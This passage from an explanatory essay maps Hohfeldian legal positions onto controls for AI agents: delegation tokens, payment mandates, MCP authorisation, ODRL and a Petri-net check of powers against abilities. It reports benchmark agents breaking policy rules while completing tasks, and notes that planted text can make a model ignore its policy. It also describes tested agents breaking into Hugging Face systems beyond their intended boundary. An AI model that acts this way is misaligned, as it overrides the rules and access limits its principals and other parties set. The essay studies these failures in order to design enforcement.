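For copying, the delegation token shows that this agent's acts count as using Ben's liberty. For purchases, it shows that Ben gave the agent a power to bind him, and each limit on that power is a disability. The token contains none of Ana's claims, so the duties to pay and to delete remain in the licence.

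*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same login standard, requires each further delegation to confer no more permissions than the delegator holds. The rule is sound for liberties but fits powers badly, because a hospital administrator may have the power to let doctors read records that she has no liberty to read herself.

### Signed mandates for payments

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents for purchases by AI agents. A Checkout Mandate concerns the goods, and a Payment Mandate concerns the money. When Ben is not present to approve each purchase, the process runs like this:

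1. Ben approves limits, for example twelve photographs from Ana's store for at most 120 euros. He does so on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software uses no language model. The resulting "open" mandates contain the agent's public key.
2. Ana's store sends the agent a signed checkout for twelve copies.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout with its own key.
4. The store checks the checkout against Ben's limits. The provider of his payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, does the same for the payment. Both must use deterministic code for this, even if they use a language model elsewhere.
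5. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment, and the credential provider also receives the payment receipt. The receipts can serve with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

In Hohfeld's terms, the open mandate gives the agent a power, and the agent exercises it through the closed mandate. If the store accepts, Ben owes the 120 euros and Ana has the matching claim.

AP2 also forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected, to prevent it from using the same authority twice. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so Ben's wallet should keep its own total. The specification does not cover passing a mandate to a second agent or the duties in clauses 3 and 4, which are unrelated to payment.

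### Access tokens in the Model Context Protocol

The authorisation rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply OAuth to the connection between agents and tools. Their reach is wide: Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits above 400 million. If Ana's store used them, a first request would go as follows:

1. The agent's software asks for a photograph without a token.
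2. The store refuses and names the scope that the request needs, such as `photos:copy`.
3. The software sends Ben to an authorisation server, where he logs in and approves that scope.
4. The server issues a token for Ana's store alone, and the store must reject tokens meant for any other service.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. If a later request needs a wider scope, the store names it and the software can go back to Ben.

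These steps suit someone who connects an agent to his own calendar, because the protocol has the software act "on behalf of a resource owner". Ana owns the photographs, so Ben will be approving access to her files unless the authorisation server checks the licence before it issues a scope. The specification does not say how that server should work.

The token carries none of Hohfeld's positions. Like an XACML Permit, it enables the agent to obtain a file, and at most it is evidence that Ben consented. Authorisation is also optional, so a store can offer its files through the protocol without checking anyone.

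### A mandate that a program evaluates before each act

Blycha and colleagues object that keys and tokens establish only that an agent may connect to a system. The law also has to settle for whom the agent acts, whether it had authority, what rights and obligations result, and who is liable. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a design for answering these questions at the speed at which agents act:

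1. Ben registers his agent. The public record omits his name but ties the agent to him as the responsible legal person.
2. He attaches an Agent Workforce Mandate, which pairs ordinary legal wording with clauses that a program can evaluate.
3. Before each governed act, a separate program called the legal interlock applies the mandate and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate or forward. A denied act does not go ahead.
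4. The agent shows Ana's store a signed credential, and the store checks it against the register.
5. The system records the verdict, and Ben can amend or revoke the mandate.

The mandate states the agent's powers and their limits, and the register links the resulting duties to Ben. Ana and Ben can also record their contract in the same form, so that the programs on both sides apply the same version. The record would then include her claims and his immunity against having the contract ended sooner. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it can only narrow the authority it passes on, and Ben remains answerable even after the second agent no longer exists.

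AULA therefore represents more of Hohfeld's positions than a delegation token or a payment mandate does, but it is the furthest of the three from use. Blycha and colleagues expect each jurisdiction to set up a register eventually, describe their method for handling agents that copy themselves as conceptual, and list empirical validation among the open questions. An agent copied onto hardware outside the system would have no register entry, and only parties that require one would refuse to deal with it.

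### Delegation in ODRL

On the ODRL mailing list, Cornejo (2025), who develops authorisation software, described a rule that limits an agent by time and number of uses. In Hohfeld's terms, these limits are conditions on a liberty. Cornejo (2026) recommended the model for chains of delegation in which the acting agent is unknown until run time.

A machine-readable rights file can specify which agent may copy, but it cannot establish that a request comes from that agent. A message on a W3C mailing list makes this point and adds that every system except an authentication system relies on an earlier check. A delegation rule in ODRL would therefore need something like South and colleagues' tokens alongside it.

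The delegation example is separate from the ODRL profile for AI. The community group published the first draft of that profile on 27 May 2026 (W3C, 2026). W3C's *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary*, marked as a very early and incomplete draft, defines actions such as data mining and indexing but has no terms for an agent's principal or authority. Its one example permits training on a dataset for research and development and prohibits another AI use.

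A Permission with these terms carries a liberty, and a Prohibition carries a duty, but only if the policy grants something. The example policy is a Set, which grants nothing. Ana could still use the vocabulary in her Agreement with Ben to prohibit training on her photographs. Clause 1 excludes that use only by implication.

### Terms for agents that have no contract

Ana's public pages also attract agents whose principals she has never dealt with. The oldest way to address them is `robots.txt`, a file in which a website lists the paths that named programs should avoid. South and colleagues call it "a guide, not a rule" and say it has no legal force. They would keep the file and add an entry called AgentBot that directs agents to a route where they can present credentials.

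W3C's draft lists four newer vocabularies specifically for AI uses: AI Preferences, the training and data mining assertion of the Creator Assertions Working Group, the PLUS licence data format, and Really Simple Licensing. It describes them as overlapping and not interoperable. An owner who wants every crawler to be able to read a preference may have to state it in several vocabularies.

Even if a crawler reads the term correctly, its operator may owe Ana nothing under it. When she writes that anyone may index her captions, she gives up a claim of her own, which an owner has the power to do, and every reader gains a liberty without signing anything. But to forbid everyone from training a model on the captions, she would need a power to impose duties on strangers. In general she lacks that power, which Hohfeld calls a disability, and the strangers have a corresponding immunity.

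The prohibition can still matter, because the duty may come from another source. Where copyright law already forbids the copying, Ana's line records that she has not waived her claim. A statute can also give the line itself legal effect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, for example by machine-readable means. An owner who publishes the prohibition to reserve that right exercises a power granted by the legislature.

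Ana's remaining option is a contract. If the stranger's agent has to accept her terms before it can download anything, its acceptance may bind its principal. South and colleagues cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 American states, under which automated processes can form agreements. But fetching a page that contains a preference is weak evidence of acceptance, and if a crawler doesn't identify its principal, Ana has nobody to enforce the contract against.

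### How well models keep to a written policy

Ben could also put the licence into the agent's context, the text the model reads before it acts, and tell the agent to comply. Benchmarks suggest he should not rely on this alone.

MAC-Bench, the benchmark in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), checks the full record of each agent's tool calls against small executable rules derived from regulations.

| Model | Success rate | Compliance rate |
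|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% |

If both rates count the same tasks, GPT-5 reached its goal while breaking a rule in at least 63% of them. The more successful of these two models was also slightly less compliant. Across models and settings, compliance often fell sharply when the tests put agents under pressure, for instance through urgency or a claim of authority. Newer models may well do better, and the rates depend on how strict the rules are. They therefore cannot be used to predict how often Ben's agent would break his licence.

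In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested later models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to refuse a request that the company's policy rules out, and others require it to carry out a change correctly (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Kang and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, independently each time, would pass only about 66% of tasks by this measure.

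When a second agent read the same conversation, compared the proposed action with the policy and suggested corrections, the share rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So with only the policy in its context, GPT 5.4 must have failed at least once on at least 12% of the tasks.

A test of this type can also miss breaches. τ²-bench scores the final state of the database and a set of statements about the outcome. *PROBE* (2026) criticises benchmarks that check only fixed paths or end states, because an agent can skip a required confirmation and still finish correctly. Such a test can miss a breach of clause 2 in the same way. If the agent copies a photograph and pays a minute later, the final records contain one copy and one payment, just as if it had paid first.

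### Instructions in the context or a separate check

South and colleagues conclude that plain-language limits are "not reliable enough" to use as the only safeguard. The model may misread an ambiguous phrase, and someone can plant text that causes it to ignore the policy. If the store makes the originals read-only, the agent can't alter them in either case. South and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a language model translates Ben's instructions into structured rules, Ben reviews the rules, and a conventional program enforces them. They admit that he may overlook translation errors.

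Such a program handles resources better than tasks. It can distinguish photograph 7 from a letter, but it cannot directly determine which book the photograph is for. Kang and colleagues add that compliance often depends on the conversation, such as whether the user has confirmed a change, so a program that checks only the proposed call would miss some violations. Their second agent caught more violations than such checks and blocked fewer actions, but it is still a language model and can misread the policy too.

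For the photograph licence, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Clause | What a conventional program can check | What remains for a model or for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The photograph, the agent's mandate and the date | Whether the copy is really for the agreed book |
| 2 | An unused payment before each copy | Whether the copy is worth 10 euros |
| 3 | The age of copies inside the store | Copies on Ben's own computer |
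| 4 | Read-only access to the originals | Nothing |
| 5 | Whether Ben has already authorised a firm | Whether Ben wanted this firm |
| 6 | Seven days from a notice recorded in the store | A notice that arrives by ordinary email |
| 7 | Refusal of the letters | Whether to ask Ana for them |

A program can check the middle column reliably only while the agent cannot bypass the check. That condition failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

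## Comparing what an agent may do with what it can do

Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, cite the Hugging Face break-in as a case where agents used the tools they had for a task to get past the boundary their designers intended. They propose a model that describes both what each agent can do and which legal positions it holds, so designers can look for mismatches before deployment.

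eFLINT can already link a physical act to its legal effect, and Symboleo can represent powers. What Marino and colleagues find missing is a separate model of the process itself, including the resources that acts use up, against which a program could check the positions.

### Petri nets

The model of the process is a Petri net, a diagram with exact rules for how it changes. Circles, called places, hold tokens, and boxes, called transitions, stand for events. An arrow from a place to a transition means the event uses up a token from that place, and an arrow in the other direction means the event adds one to it.

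Clause 2 of the photograph licence is a small example. Each payment by Ben puts a token in the place *paid*, and each copy removes one. After three payments, the transition "copy" can happen three times before another payment is needed. ODRL's published definitions could not express this.

The number of tokens in each place is called the marking, written M, and it is the state of the process. A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds enough tokens. When a transition *t* fires, the count in each place *p* connected to it changes like this:

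M′(*p*) = M(*p*) − W(*p*, *t*) + W(*t*, *p*)

W is the number of tokens an arrow carries, and it is zero where there is no arrow. If arrows in both directions between a place and a transition carry the same number of tokens, the event requires those tokens but leaves them there. A storage key works this way, since using the key does not use it up.

An enabled transition does not have to fire. If it did, rules about conduct would be pointless, because every agent would take each action as soon as it became possible.

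Earlier work in Amsterdam took this approach. *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, used a Petri net of a sale to analyse Hohfeld's positions. The three later published *A Petri Net-Based Notation for Normative Modeling* (2018).

### From a net to a governed net

The rest of the framework consists of a few definitions:

- The **agent mapping** lists, for each transition, the agents who can perform it.
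- An agent has the **ability** to perform *t* when the mapping lists it for *t* and *t* is enabled at the current marking.
- A transition is **realisable** if some series of events could still lead to a marking that enables it.
- A **position** is a power or a duty of a named agent to perform a transition, written pow(*a*, *t*) or duty(*a*, *t*). The positions in force at a given moment form the institutional state, I.
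- A **reactive rule** starts or ends one position when a given transition fires. A rule without a trigger sets a position at the outset.
- A **governed net** consists of a Petri net, an agent mapping, a policy made of reactive rules, and a starting marking. Its state is the pair (M, I).

Each event therefore moves tokens and updates I by removing the positions that the rules end and adding those they start.

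Marino and colleagues then apply two tests to every state. A state is legitimate if each act an agent can perform now is covered by a power that the agent holds. An ability without such a power is unsupported. A state is grounded if each position in force covers at least one act that its holder can perform now or might still become able to perform. A position that covers no such act is empty. A state that is both legitimate and grounded is aligned.

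### The owner, the broker and the creditor

In an example from Marino and colleagues, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a power to sell them for her. She can instruct him to sell, and she can terminate the arrangement. A creditor can make the broker bankrupt and then seize the goods. The example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, and they say they are not modelling real consignment law.

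The broker can sell only while three tokens are present: the goods, the owner's instruction, and the mandate, which stands for the arrangement still being active. The policy looks like this:

| Event | Who can perform it | Positions that start | Positions that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outset | | Owner's powers to instruct and to terminate; broker's power to sell; creditor's power to bankrupt | |
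| Instruct | Owner | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | | Broker's duty to sell |
| Terminate | Owner | | Broker's power to sell; owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell; creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | Creditor | | Creditor's power to seize |

Each row looks reasonable by itself. The defects appear when the events happen in certain orders.

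| Order of events | Can the broker sell? | Positions about selling | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, sell | No, the goods are gone | Power | The power outlives the goods |
| Instruct, bankrupt | Yes | Duty, no power | The ability outlives the power |
| Instruct, bankrupt, seize | No, the goods are gone | Duty | The duty can no longer be performed |

After an ordinary sale, the broker keeps a power to sell goods he no longer has. The power lasts until the owner terminates the arrangement or he goes bankrupt.

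The bankruptcy case is more serious. The rules end the broker's power, but the goods, the instruction and the mandate token remain, so he can still sell. His duty to sell also remains, because no rule ends it at bankruptcy. The rules therefore require him to do something he has no power to do. The two tests report that he can sell without that power, but they do not flag the duty, because a sale is still possible.

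If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker can no longer fulfil his duty to sell them. The same happens under the policy if the owner instructs the broker to sell and then terminates the mandate, since the broker cannot sell without one.

These defects can all occur even if no one misbehaves, and a drafter who checked the policy one row at a time could easily miss them. If every place can hold only a limited number of tokens, the number of states is finite, so a program could in principle visit every state.

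### Why editing the policy cannot change an ability

Marino and colleagues prove that the policy does not affect what agents can do. They prove this by comparing the governed net with the Petri net inside it.

The governed net and the Petri net can reach exactly the same markings. Any sequence of events in the governed net is also possible in the Petri net once the positions are ignored, because firing always follows the Petri net's rules. Conversely, any sequence in the Petri net is possible in the governed net, because the positions that start and end can be worked out after every event. Ability depends only on the marking and the agent mapping, so it is the same under every policy, including an empty one.

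Both tests have the form "if A, then B", so a designer can repair a failure of either one by making A false or B true.

| Defect | Take something away | Add something |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported ability | Change the system so that the agent can no longer perform the act | Change the policy to grant a power |
| Empty position | Change the policy to end the position | Change the system so that the act becomes possible |

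The framework accepts only the repairs in the middle column, so an unsupported ability can be removed only by changing the system, and an empty position only by changing the policy. Additions need a separate justification, since granting a power for every unsupported ability would legalise whatever a faulty system allowed.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, which give the policy no way to block an event. It is consistent with XACML, where editing a policy does change what an agent can obtain, because an XACML policy has that effect through an enforcement point. The XACML policy and its enforcement point therefore belong in the Petri net, while Ana's licence belongs in the reactive rules.

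Marino and colleagues repair the consignment by making selling, terminating and bankruptcy each use up the mandate token, and by letting the owner instruct only while the token remains. They also extend the policy so that each of these three events ends the initial powers and the duty to sell. Every reachable state is then aligned. A net in which nothing could happen would also pass both tests, so they require a repair to keep certain outcomes possible, here a sale, a termination and a seizure.

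Because there is only one mandate token, the repair also prevents the creditor from making the broker bankrupt once the broker has sold the goods. A designer can remove that ability in a model, but nobody can take it away from a real creditor. The method therefore suits systems whose designer controls the abilities in question, such as Ana's store.

### Ana's notice and the working key

Suppose Ana gives notice under clause 6, seven days pass, and the agent's storage key still works. The framework needs two adjustments to model this.

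It has only two kinds of position, powers and duties. That suits the broker, because selling changes who owns the goods, but copying a photograph needs only a liberty. Ana's net therefore has a third kind of position, lib(*a*, *t*), which counts as covering an act. The proof still works because it doesn't depend on what kind of position a rule starts or ends.

The tests also compare the positions and abilities of the same agent. Ben holds the liberty while his software holds the key, so under a literal encoding the tests would report the liberty as empty and the ability as unsupported in every state. The net below therefore treats Ben and his software as one party, which means it can't detect when the software exceeds its mandate from Ben.

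An asterisk marks a place that holds a token at the outset. Payments, the book and the end date are left out.

```
(running *) --> [give notice: Ana] --> (notice) --> [lapse: store] --> (ended)

(key *) <--> [copy: Ben]
```

The policy has these rules:

- At the outset, Ben has a liberty to copy and Ana has a power to give notice.
- When Ana gives notice, her power ends and the store gets a power to record the lapse.
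- When the licence lapses, Ben's liberty and the store's power end.

The store's power is a formality, because the licence legally ends when the week is over, whoever records it. The store needs the power only because the framework attributes every event to an agent and requires that agent to have a power to bring the event about.

| State | Tokens | Can Ben copy? | Is he at liberty to? | Result |
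|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before notice | running, key | Yes | Yes | Aligned |
| During the seven days | notice, key | Yes | Yes | Aligned |
| **After the lapse** | **ended, key** | **Yes** | **No** | **Unsupported ability** |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls this kind of failure, in which a token outlasts the consent that justified it, "stale authorization". The survey found almost no work on retiring tokens when the authority behind them lapses.

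Rewording clause 6 would not help, and neither would adding a prohibition to the policy. The repair is one new arrow, which makes the lapse use up the key:

```
(running *) --> [give notice: Ana] --> (notice) --> [lapse: store] --> (ended)

^

|
                                      [copy: Ben] <--> (key *)
```

After the lapse Ben has neither the liberty nor the key, so all three states are aligned.

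If the arrow led to "give notice", Ben would lose his access a week early, and his liberty would be empty for those seven days. The accepted repair for an empty position is to end it, but that would deprive Ben of the notice period that clause 6 gives him, so the arrow would have to be moved instead.

Deletion causes a similar problem. Suppose the working copies are in Ana's store and the agent needs the same key to delete them. If the key is cancelled at the lapse, Ben cannot perform his duty under clause 3, and the accepted repair would release him from it. Ana can avoid this by issuing separate keys for copying and deleting and cancelling only the copying key. Compared with the original system, this removes only the ability to copy after the lapse.

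### What counts as the key in a real store

In practice, access often depends on more than one key. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, offers presigned URLs, links that give access to a file for a set period. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, such a link generally stops working early if someone revokes, deletes or deactivates the credential that created it. If Ana's store created every customer's links with one credential, deactivating it would cut off all of them. With a separate credential for each licence, the store could cut off only Ben.

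A queued job can also outlast the key. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, but a job already in a queue can still run. In the paper's simulated tests, a scheduled effect got through when a run only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. Adding a block at the point where the effect would happen stopped it. In Ana's net, every queued job and derived credential would need its own place and its own arrow to the lapse. But shutting down everything connected with Ben's task could stop legitimate work, because a shared worker may also be acting under someone else's valid authority.

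*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revocation cannot recall information already delivered, so for the copies Ben has already downloaded, Ana has only her claim that he delete them.

### Limits of the framework

Marino and colleagues analyse only one example, the consignment, and they repaired it by hand. They report no use in a deployed system and leave efficient checking and automatic repair to future work. The net for the licence has three states, but a realistic store would have many more. For example, ten keys that can each be active or cancelled give up to 1,024 markings.

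Their nets also represent the order of events but not the time between them. In Ana's net, the lapse can fire a minute after her notice or never, so the store's clock has to measure the seven days. Groundedness is similarly weak, because it requires only that an act could still happen. In an earlier study, *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues attached probabilities to transitions, such as a 30% chance of scoring in a model of table football, but they have not yet connected these probabilities to positions.

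Void acts are harder to model. A reactive rule takes effect whether or not the person who acted had the power, so if Ben's letter to Falk starts a liberty to copy, his later letter to Roth starts one too. The designer could make the first letter use up a token that the second would need. But then the net would show Ben as unable to write to Roth, when he can write but the letter has no legal effect.

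The framework also assumes that there is one institutional state for everybody and that all conflicts between rules are already resolved. Ana's licence, the store's general terms and the spending limit at Ben's bank come from different parties, who may disagree about which rule prevails. Someone has to settle those disagreements before the tests can run.
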